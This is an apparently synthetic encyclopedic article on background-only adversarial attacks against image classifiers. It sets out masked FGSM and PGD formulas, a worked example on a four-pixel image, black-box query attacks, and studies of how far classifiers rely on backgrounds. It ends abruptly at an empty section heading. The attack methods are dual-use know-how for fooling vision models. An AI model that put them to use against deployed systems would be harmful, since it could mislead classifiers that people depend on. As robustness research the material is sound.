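# Adversarial perturbations of image backgrounds

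## What is a background attack on an image classifier?

A background attack changes the pixels around an object in a photograph, but not the object's own pixels, so that an image classifier mislabels the object. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The altered picture is a type of adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake.

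*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a background attack on a photograph of a snail. Inception v3, a standard research classifier of that period, labelled the original a snail with a confidence of 0.88. The researchers then put a box around the snail, left the pixels inside it unchanged and altered the rest, about 71 per cent of the picture, so slightly that the two photographs look almost identical. Inception v3 labelled the new photograph a bakery, and its confidence in "snail" fell to about two in a million. The same method caused it to label a hen a potter's wheel and a great white shark a parachute.

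Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the wider phenomenon, adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that barely perceptible changes to an image could switch the label a network gave it, and that the same changes often worked on other networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation and a fast way to compute such changes, which in both papers covered the whole image rather than just the background.

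### From pixel values to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. The snail photograph is a colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 270,000 numbers in total. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to between 0 and 1.

The network passes the list through a series of layers. In the typical design that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer yields one score s(k) for every class k. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

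p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

People read p(k) as the classifier's confidence in class k. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label is the class with the highest score.

The margin measures how safely the correct class, y, is in front:

margin = s(y) − max s(k), taken over all k other than y

The label is wrong when the original class's lead over the other classes falls below zero. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) bases its attack directly on this lead and stops once the lead is gone.

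Most attacks instead use the loss, the number that engineers minimize when they train the network. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(y), which is near zero when the network is confident and right. For the snail, it rose from 0.13 to 12.9. The gradient tells the attacker how fast the loss changes with each of the 270,000 pixel values. A computer calculates it by backpropagation, which is also used in training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it for a fixed set of pictures.

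### The attack problem and the mask

Write x for the original picture and x + d for the altered one, so that d is the perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's task as a maximisation over a set of allowed perturbations:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here L is the loss and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 to form a valid image. On that scale, a budget of 1/255 permits a change of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the 0.05 that Li and Chen allowed is almost 13 steps. Earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest d that produced it.

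A background attack adds one condition, by way of a mask M with an entry for every pixel value:

d = M ⊙ d, where Mᵢ = 0 on the object and Mᵢ = 1 everywhere else

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the equation can hold only if d is zero everywhere on the object. Rothberg and colleagues got the same effect by giving each pixel its own budget, zero inside the box and ε outside. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general form with one budget for the foreground and another for the background. Equal budgets give the ordinary whole-image attack, and a foreground budget of zero gives a pure background attack. The paper's illustrations also perturb the foreground, with a budget of 4/255 against 20/255 for the background, so its results do not isolate the background.

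It matters whether the mask is applied while the perturbation is being computed or only afterwards. Rothberg and colleagues believed theirs was the first attack to make limited changes to background pixels only. Four years earlier, however, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) had tested perturbations that lay only on the background, in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They computed each perturbation for the whole image and then used a mask to remove the part on the object. The remaining part was not optimized to work alone, because it was computed together with the changes that the mask removed. Even if it does little harm, a perturbation computed for the background from the start may do a great deal.

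### Computing the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, follows from a simple case. Suppose a score were just a weighted sum of n pixel values, and no value could change by more than ε. The score rises most when every value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The rise is εmn, where m is the average absolute weight, so it grows with n even though the limit per value stays the same. With 270,000 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the score rises by 10.6, although no pixel value changes by more than one intensity level. If only the background values may change, which are 71 per cent of the total in the snail photograph, the score still rises by 7.5, provided the weights are as large in the background as on the object.

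A real network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave nearly enough like one for the gradient to take the place of the weights. With the mask added, their formula is

d = ε · M ⊙ sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixel values and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. The whole attack costs one gradient calculation. Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture. In their survey, Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cite an experiment with unmasked FGSM on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs behind most of this research. The error rate stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent while the budget went from 2 to 32 steps. Sixteen times the budget bought almost nothing.

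Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · M ⊙ sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε, and the projection Π returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a background pixel starts at 120, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 1, four upward steps bring it to 124. A fifth would bring it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the value decreases again. The object's pixels never change, but they are part of the input whenever the gradient is calculated, so each step depends on how this particular object's score responds to its surroundings.

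PGD can stop at a perturbation that is only better than its neighbours, so attackers often run it from several random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of several small pictures (handwritten digits and 32-pixel photographs) and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They did not use a mask, so this pattern may not hold when only the background can change. Still, Rothberg and colleagues used PGD on the snail, and Tong and colleagues adapted it.

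### What the attacker knows and aims for

The formulas above need the gradient, so they describe a white-box attack, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an attack with full knowledge of the system. NIST regards such attacks mainly as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings but may be able to submit images and see the model's answers. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, for example when the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights.

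An attacker who cannot access the classifier's gradients has two main options. One is to query the classifier repeatedly. Li and Chen's method submits a picture with random noise, reads the scores, and makes the noise values that lowered the margin more probable in the next round. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a network he does have and hopes that it also works on the target. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) did this with medical scans. They computed background perturbations on four versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and then tested the scans on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others. These models answer in sentences and are not plain classifiers, and the attack optimised text as well as pixels, but it used the masked background formula given above.

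Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. In the snail example, the attack only raised the loss for "snail", and the resulting label happened to be "bakery". The wrong label can also be similar to the correct one. In the same experiment, the tarantula was classified as a wolf spider, which counts as a success although many people would make the same mistake. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t, so it lowers L(x + d, t) instead of raising L(x + d, y). Some targets are much easier to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. A success rate for targeted attacks is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to.

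### Drawing the line between object and background

The mask has to come from somewhere, and researchers have used three methods.

The easiest way to separate an object from its background is with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. Luo and colleagues and Li and Chen used the boxes that come with ImageNet, while Rothberg and colleagues generated them with MobileNet, a small network. Few objects are rectangular, so the corners of the box contain background that the attacker may not change, which makes the attack harder than necessary. If the box is too tight, part of the object falls outside it, where the attacker can change it. Rothberg and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the pixels they changed did not belong to the background. Li and Chen also used the boxes to select images, attacking only those with at least a tenth of their area outside the box, which excluded objects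 that fill the frame.

Segmentation follows the outline of the object pixel by pixel. Tong and colleagues used such outlines for one of their datasets and counted any other objects in the scene as background. Ghosh and colleagues used MedSAM, a segmentation network for medical images, to mark the region that matters for the diagnosis, and then attacked only the ten largest square patches outside it. An outline leaves more of the background available to attack than a box does, but it depends on the segmentation network being right, and fur, glass and blurred edges have no exact boundary. Even a perfect outline leaves out the object's shadow and reflection, so an attack on them is a background attack by definition, although those pixels carry information about the object's shape.

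For their other datasets, Tong and colleagues used predicted eye fixations. The model DeepGaze II estimates how likely people are to look at each pixel, and every pixel above the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates counts as foreground. This method needs no list of known objects, so it works on any picture, and it suits a study of what people notice. But the areas people are likely to look at may not match the object the label names. The flank of a horse can count as background while a sign behind the horse counts as foreground. A point with a very high estimate also raises the midpoint, which shrinks the foreground around that point. Results with such masks are therefore more direct evidence about human attention than about the role of pixels outside the object.

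### Measuring the size of the change

Six measures of distortion recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Maximum change (L∞) | The largest change to any single pixel value, which is what ε limits. |
| Euclidean norm (L2) | The square root of the sum of all squared changes. |
| PSNR | The largest possible pixel value set against the average squared change, in decibels; higher means less distortion. |
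| SSIM | The similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical. |
| LPIPS | The distance between the internal responses of a neural network to the two pictures; 0 means identical. |
| CIEDE2000 | The difference between colours as people perceive it, by a standard formula; 0 means identical. |

Altered images within the same limit on maximum change can differ in their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. Li and Chen show two altered versions of a photograph of an Italian greyhound, both within a maximum change of 0.05 and both labelled "whippet". One has an SSIM of 0.718 and the other 0.920, because the second attack placed its changes where they disturb the picture less.

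A mask alone also improves some of these figures. If every value in a 300 by 300 picture changes by one step, the Euclidean norm is 2.0 and the PSNR is 48.1 decibels. Confining the same change to 71 per cent of the picture gives 1.7 and 49.6 decibels, although the altered pixels look the same in both cases. The maximum change stays at 1/255. Carlini and Wagner, who used norms of this kind, wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

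### Faint, unsuspicious and replaced backgrounds

The phrase "adversarial background" can refer to three different things. One is a faint perturbation, as in the snail photograph, where the scene stays the same and the changes are kept small so that nobody notices them.

Tong and colleagues aim for a change that people may well see but do not take as a sign of tampering. They point out that an invisible change is certain not to raise suspicion, but that some visible changes don't raise it either. One of their examples is a photograph of bears with a background budget of 40/255, ten times the foreground budget in their milder illustrations. The bears are still easy to recognize despite the strong noise.

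Other work replaces the original background entirely. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes objects pasted onto backgrounds that were chosen at random, not computed to deceive the network. In one example, an ordinary classifier labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces the whole area around the objects with a pattern computed to stop detectors, which are networks that locate objects in a scene, from finding them. Backgrounds can also mislead a classifier in unedited photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) identified ordinary photographs in which the classifier labelled the object correctly when shown it alone, but gave the full picture the same wrong label that it gave the background. These made up about 3 per cent of one model's predictions.

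Replacing a background leaves no useful perturbation budget, since almost every pixel outside the object may be new. The example of the jay on a beach is evidence that a classifier relies on context, but it doesn't show whether changing each pixel of the jay's original background by a few steps would have had the same effect.

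## Why do pixels outside the object affect the predicted label?

Ordinary training supplies photographs and labels but no masks marking the objects, so any pixel that helps to lower the loss can influence the scores, wherever it lies in the picture. Background pixels matter for two separate reasons. First, objects and scenes occur together in the training photographs, so the scene helps to predict the label. Replacing a forest with a beach exploits this learned context. Second, tens of thousands of background values each have a tiny effect on the scores, and these effects add up when an attacker shifts every value in the direction that raises the loss, as FGSM does. Changing each value by two intensity levels leaves the forest looking like a forest and relies mainly on this accumulation.

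### Scenes that predict the label

For *Noise or Signal*, Kai Xiao and three colleagues at MIT built ImageNet-9, a dataset that separates information in the object from information in the scene. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They then made seven altered versions of the pictures.

| Version | Object | Background |
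|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

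Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled about 40 to 50 per cent of new pictures correctly, where guessing would give 11 per cent. Networks trained on ordinary pictures of the nine classes did almost as well on the background-only pictures (Only-BG-T), at 42 to 46 per cent, but networks trained on the whole of ImageNet scored only 12 to 21 per cent. In tests, neither finer classes nor more data explained much of the difference. Some of the accuracy comes from the size of the removed box, which is a clue to what was in it, rather than from the scenery. A network trained only on objects against black still labelled about 23 per cent of the background-only pictures correctly.

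The researchers measured the effect of a swap by comparing accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Both contain pasted objects with the same rough edges, so the difference comes from the scene. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 89.9 to 75.6 per cent when it had trained on the nine classes, and from 82.3 to 76.3 per cent when it had trained on all of ImageNet. Across all the networks, accuracy fell by 13 to 22 percentage points after training on the nine classes and by 6 to 14 after training on ImageNet.

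Backgrounds chosen to cause errors were far more effective. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tested made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. Individual backgrounds succeeded less often. The most effective insect scene made the network label 52 per cent of the non-insect objects "insect", and most insect scenes were much less effective.

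In unedited photographs, context helps more often than it hurts. The original background misled the network in roughly 3 per cent of cases, whereas the network labelled about 35 per cent of the photographs correctly with their original background but wrongly after a random swap. The second figure probably overstates how often the original background was needed, because the new background may have caused some of the errors. Even so, the imbalance explains why training preserves the network's reliance on backgrounds. More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong.

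### Background reliance in recent models

Newer networks still use the scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 of them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a version of CLIP. It erased the object from 1,137 photographs with an inpainting program, which fills a hole with invented scenery, and had the networks classify the results using ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Six representative networks gave the missing object's label 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Inpainting may have inflated these numbers. *Noise or Signal* avoided it because such a program might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues inspected every filled picture, but a network may pick up traces that a person misses.

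They also pasted objects onto 260 of these backgrounds, in 953,862 combinations, and ranked each combination by how different the object was from the one originally in the background. They measured this difference by comparing the weights that trained classifiers use for the two classes. Accuracy fell gradually as the difference grew, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest matches to the most distant, and CLIP showed the same pattern. The average decline was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjustment for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of particular cutouts and backgrounds. The curve had a different shape when they measured difference by a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. The result therefore concerns classes with similar classifier weights, which may not be the classes that people consider related.

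Results on ImageNet-9 suggest that networks' reliance on backgrounds has fallen modestly at best since 2020. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports how much accuracy fell between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand for three transformers that learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP did. The drop was 11.1 points with the SigLIP training method, 11.3 with LeVLJEPA and 12.1 with InfoNCE, the type of loss that CLIP uses. The ResNet-50 from 2020, trained on the nine classes, lost 14.3 points. The comparison is loose because the newer networks learned from captions first, and only a simple final classifier was specific to ImageNet-9.

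When objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, some of the drop in accuracy comes from the cutting and pasting itself. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, a ResNet-18 scored 70.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 57.2 per cent on objects pasted onto one of ten scenes, such as a beach or a city. A network that learned to mask irrelevant regions reached 60.0 per cent. The test did not include objects pasted onto suitable scenes, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point drop is due to the scenery.

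Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controlled for the effect of pasting by pasting objects back onto their own surroundings and excluding classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably. Li used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find which assignment of eight background types to eight object types reduced accuracy most. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half scored 43.7 per cent with this assignment and 50.3 per cent with random ones.

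The effect varies widely around the average, depending on the object. Compared with a plain grey background, buildings lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points and clouds lowered it by only 4, while no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2. Rare combinations can't be the whole explanation, since 37 per cent of the aeroplane photographs in Li's source collection also show a building. However, the classifiers trained on a different collection, in which that combination may have been rarer.

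Other work also finds that the background's effect depends heavily on the class. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. Many classes lost accuracy, but others hardly changed or even improved. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found that mostly the same classes lost accuracy in each version, with exceptions such as one class that lost about 80 per cent of its accuracy with one version and 20 per cent with another. The background can even influence the label more than the foreground does. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that combined a person doing one activity with the setting of another. CLIP named the setting's activity in 15.1 per cent of cases and the person's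 in 4.3 per cent.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured the background's effect on the margin itself by pasting birds onto land and water scenes, keeping the bird's size and position fixed. They tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP. Exchanging one scene for another of the same type changed the margin 60 to 72 per cent as much as exchanging land for water. Much of the background's influence thus comes from details that have little to do with the kind of place it shows.

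### Many small effects in one direction

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, has 150,528 values. Suppose that half of them, 75,264, belong to the background and that the margin has a gradient of size 0.005 at each, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The number 0.005 is only illustrative. An attacker who moves every background value by two intensity levels, 2/255, in the harmful direction lowers the margin by

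(2/255) × 0.005 × 75,264 ≈ 2.95

If the correct class was ahead by 2.5, the margin is now about −0.45 and the label is wrong.

If each value moves by the same amount but up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical result grows with the square root of the number of values:

(2/255) × 0.005 × √75,264 ≈ 0.011

This is about 274 times smaller. Random changes would have to move every value by about 465 levels to shift the margin by a typical 2.5, but only 255 levels exist. The two perturbations have the same maximum change and the same Euclidean norm, but one is dangerous because of its pattern of signs, which the attacker gets from the gradient.

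The calculation treats the network as a weighted sum, so it ignores the changes in the gradient that PGD follows from step to step. It also ignores how gradients vary from pixel to pixel. The total depends on their average size, and if the average in the background were 0.002, the margin would fall by only 1.18 and the label would not change. The calculation does not account for values already at 0 or 255, which can move in only one direction. It also considers the correct class's lead over only one rival, but a different class may overtake that rival along the way, which would help the attacker.

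The linear picture also doesn't explain why a network has gradients in the background. One reason is that networks learn to use the background as context, but a network may also respond to fine patterns there that carry no information about the scene.

### Random noise on the object and around it

Random noise does reduce accuracy when it is strong enough, and researchers can use it to compare the two regions. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They added noise either to the object or to the background and calculated the relative foreground sensitivity:

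RFS = (A_b − A_f) / (2 · min(Ā, 1 − Ā))

A_b is the accuracy with noise in the background, A_f is the accuracy with noise on the object, and Ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between A_b and A_f at that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background.

On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, but for ships, background noise often did more. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the networks highlighted water and coastlines for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became less sensitive to the background relative to the object, while the relative sensitivity of ResNets stayed about the same. Networks that learned by matching pairs of inputs, including CLIP, tended to depend more on the background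 than those that learned from labels.

The noise had a standard deviation of 30 to 210 intensity levels, making it much stronger than a faint perturbation. In the worked example, even noise this strong would typically move the margin by only 0.16 to 1.13. The damage probably comes more from noise hiding the scene, or creating textures absent from the training data, than from a sum of small linear effects. RFS is therefore better evidence of how much a network relies on what a region shows than of how vulnerable it is to an attack of two levels per value.

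### How background values reach the score

In a convolutional network, each value in the first layer depends on a small window of the picture, often 3 by 3 pixels, called its receptive field. A second layer of the same kind extends the receptive field to 5 by 5 pixels and a third to 7 by 7, and layers that skip positions make it grow faster. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, it is wider than the 224-pixel picture, although pixels near its centre usually have the most influence. Even a value computed at the middle of the object can therefore depend on background pixels.

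The last layer of ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own list of features h(p). The network averages these lists, a step called global average pooling, and computes the score of class k as

s(k) = b(k) + (1/49) Σₚ w(k) · h(p)

where w(k) is the class's list of weights and b(k) a constant. Every position has the same share in the average. If an object covers 15 positions, the other 34 supply more than two thirds of the terms. Those terms may be small, but the formula does not discount them for lying outside the object.

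A vision transformer connects distant parts of the picture from the first layer on. ViT-B/16, a common design, cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, from which it later computes the scores. Each attention layer updates token i with a weighted average over all tokens:

update(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j)

The list v(j) carries information from token j, and the weights a(i, j) come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Changing a background patch can alter the information in its v(j). It can also increase the patch's weight, which leaves less for the patches that show the object.

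Bersch and colleagues studied this competition in ViT-B/16 by applying the final classifier separately to each patch of 75,000 of their pasted pictures. In one group of errors, many patches indicated the right object but the network still gave the wrong label. In these pictures, the class token moved towards the correct class up to the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, a measure of its closeness to that class dropped from about 48 to 23 per cent, even though the evidence in the patches grew stronger. The correct label was still among the top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases. Similar errors occurred in a transformer that averages its patches and has no class token, so the class token can't be the only cause. But in most of the extra errors on badly matched backgrounds, no patch held much evidence of the object.

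### Does less reliance on context protect against faint perturbations?

A classifier that is sensitive to a change of scene is not necessarily sensitive to faint background perturbations, and one that is sensitive to faint perturbations may barely respond to a new scene. Suppose one classifier uses only the average blueness of the background. Moving a ship from the sea to a forest might change that average by 0.4, while a perturbation with a budget of 2/255 can change it by less than 0.008. If the new scene moves the margin by 5, the perturbation moves it by about 0.1. Suppose another classifier has many small background weights with random signs, unrelated to any type of scene. A new scene has little effect on it because the contributions mostly cancel, but an attacker who knows the signs can make the contributions add up, as in the worked example.

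Adversarial training makes classifiers more resistant to faint perturbations, but in experiments it has not made them rely less on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, it did not reduce the accuracy lost when backgrounds were swapped. In the RIVAL10 tests by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, and the perturbation budget used in training made little difference. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five datasets and found that the adversarially trained ones relied more on backgrounds.

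One explanation uses a linear model with core features, which determine the correct label, and spurious features, which merely correlate with it. If the model uses only core features, the attacker concentrates on those, and the undisturbed spurious features become relatively more useful. This holds when the total size of the perturbation is limited, because the attacker has to divide it among the features. If the limit is instead on the maximum change to any feature, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount. Spurious features then help only if they vary on a larger scale than the core features, as the blueness of the sea does, because the same change barely disturbs them.

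*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports exceptions to this pattern when the training attacks have smaller budgets. Most of the evidence shows that models resistant to faint perturbations use context more, and little of it tests the reverse. The 2026 tests of current transformers and CLIP-type models described above changed the scene visibly, so they don't show which of those models a faint background perturbation would fool most easily.

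## How is a background-only perturbation found, and how often does it work?

An attacker who can compute the classifier's gradients can find a background perturbation with masked PGD. After building the mask, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, sets it to zero on the object, moves each background value one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the budget and to the valid range of 0 to 255. The attacker repeats this update until the label is wrong or a chosen number of rounds is reached.

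### Two rounds on a four-pixel picture

A small example uses a greyscale image of four pixels, two on the object and two in the background, and a two-class classifier. The margin starts at 1.0 and changes by a fixed amount for each intensity level a pixel gains. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), so raising the loss means lowering the margin. The budget is 3 levels and the step size is 2.

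| | Pixel 1 (object) | Pixel 2 (object) | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 200 | 180 | 100 | 254 |
| Effect of one level on the margin | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.134 | +0.108 | −0.081 | +0.054 |
| Sign after masking | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Round 1, before clipping | 200 | 180 | 98 | 256 |
| Round 1, after clipping | 200 | 180 | 98 | 255 |
| Round 2, before clipping | 200 | 180 | 96 | 257 |
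| Round 2, after clipping | 200 | 180 | 97 | 255 |

In the first round, pixel 3 lowers the margin by 0.6. Pixel 4 lowers it by only 0.2, because it can rise just one level before it reaches 255. The margin is now 0.2, so the label is still right. In the second round the gradients for pixels 3 and 4 are larger, at −0.135 and +0.090, but their signs are the same as before. The budget stops pixel 3 at 97 and pixel 4 cannot move, so the margin falls by another 0.3 to −0.1. The label is now wrong, although confidence in the correct class has fallen only from 0.73 to 0.48.

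If all four pixels could change, one round would lower the margin to −1.6 and the attack would stop. Erasing the changes to the object afterwards would raise the margin to 0.2, and the label would be correct again.

Researchers apply the mask in several ways. *Phantom* (2026), a method for protecting portraits from face recognition and face-swapping programs, multiplies the gradient by a mask in every round. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds masked noise to the picture and computes the gradient for the noise, so the gradient is zero wherever the mask is zero. With signed steps, both methods give the same result as Rothberg and colleagues' zero budget inside the box.

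### The 2019 attack on Inception v3

Rothberg and colleagues ran their attack on nine pictures, including the snail. On average, they changed 49.1 per cent of the pixels. Inception v3's mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among its top ten predictions for any of the altered pictures.

Before the attack, the network had mislabelled one of the nine pictures, a kite, as an umbrella. The attack made it mislabel the other eight as well. Eight is a small sample. If the pictures had been chosen at random, an attack with a success rate of only 69 per cent would still succeed on all eight about one time in twenty. The paper also gives no budget for this test, which makes the result hard to compare with later ones. The few object pixels that the imperfect boxes left open to change may also have contributed to the errors.

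The researchers tested many more pictures with two small classifiers, leaving the middle of each picture unchanged instead of drawing boxes. Accuracy fell from 99.19 to 0.08 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 95.17 to 59.26 per cent on CIFAR-10 (32-pixel colour photographs). The budget was 0.3, or about 76 intensity levels if the values run from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Even so, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most of the photographs correctly.

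### Why lost confidence is not a success rate

The confidence in the correct class doesn't show how close the other classes are. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.40 and the remaining 0.60 is spread thinly over 999 other classes, the label stays correct. In the 2019 test, the unaltered hen was labeled correctly with a confidence of only 0.38. If another class had been at 0.37, a drop of 0.02 could have changed the label.

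In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the confidence in the correct class determines whether the label is right only if it is above 0.5 or below 0.001. Above 0.5, the correct class must rank first because the others share less than half. Below 0.001, it can't rank first because the average confidence is 0.001, so some other class must have at least that much. In the 2019 test, the confidence was below 0.001 for all nine altered pictures (the highest was 0.00066, for a bassoon), so all nine must have been mislabeled.

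Two attacks can produce the same mean confidence in the correct class but have different success rates. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 on each of ten pictures. One attack lowers it to 0.45 on all ten, but no other class overtakes the correct one, so the success rate is zero. Another lowers it to zero on five pictures and has no effect on the other five, so the success rate is 50 per cent. The mean confidence after either attack is 0.45.

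Some published success rates measure drops in a model's confidence rather than wrong labels. Reddy and Gujral count an FGSM attack as successful if it cuts the confidence by at least half, but for PGD they require a wrong label. Their whole-image success rates of 76 per cent for FGSM and 100 per cent for PGD therefore measure different things.

### Finding the perturbation without gradients

The black-box method of Li and Chen searches for noise that makes this number small:

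L = max(0, s(y) − max s(k)) + λ · (1 − SSIM)

The first term is the margin, or zero once the label is wrong. The second penalizes visible distortion, with a weight λ that was 10 in the background test. Suppose the best noise so far leaves a margin of 2.0 and a distortion of 0.03, so L is 2.3. New noise with a margin of 1.9 and a distortion of 0.05 has an L of 2.4. The method treats the new noise as worse, although it brings the image closer to a wrong label.

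In the main tests, the noise at each pixel is −ε, 0 or +ε, with ε at 0.05, and is the same for red, green and blue. The three noise values are equally probable at first. After each query, the values just drawn become more probable if L is below its lowest value so far, and less probable if it is above. The next candidate is the best noise so far, with new values drawn for about 1 per cent of the pixels. Li and Chen call the background version of this search the out-of-object attack.

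The distortion penalty makes the search longer. In whole-image tests with a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack needed 356 queries on average without the penalty and always succeeded. With λ at 200, it needed 2,534 and succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time, but the distortion fell from 0.091 to 0.025. An attacker who cared less about appearance would therefore probably need fewer queries for a background-only attack too.

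### What the mask costs in queries and success

Li and Chen compared the two versions on three networks, with a limit of 40,000 queries per picture.

| Network | Success, whole image | Success, outside the box | Average queries, whole image | Average queries, outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% | 90.1% | 845 | 4,275 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.8% | 401 | 3,775 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 94.7% | 251 | 3,104 |

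The mask lowered the success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points and multiplied the average number of queries by 5 to 12. It probably hinders the attack more than this, for two reasons.

The average query counts seem to leave out the failed attacks. On Inception v3, 9.9 per cent of the attacks failed. If each failure used all 40,000 queries, failures alone would contribute 3,960 to the average of 4,275, leaving only 315 for the successes. If the averages cover only successes, an attack is expected to take about 7,800 queries on Inception v3, 6,000 on ResNet-50 and 5,100 on VGG-16 once failures are counted. That is 9 to 20 times as many as the whole-image attack takes.

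The two versions also seem to have been tested on different pictures. The out-of-object test excluded pictures with less than a tenth of their area outside the box, but the whole-image figures for ResNet-50 are identical to those from an earlier test in the paper on all 1,000 pictures. So only the whole-image results seem to include pictures with almost no background, which are presumably the hardest for a background attack.

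Li and Chen also conclude that the mask reduced distortion on all three networks. Seven of their nine measurements support this, but on VGG-16 the distortion measured by SSIM rose slightly, from 0.072 to 0.074, and on ResNet-50 the colour difference measured by CIEDE2000 rose from 0.741 to 0.805. This may be because an attack limited to fewer pixels has to change more of them.

### Background area and budget

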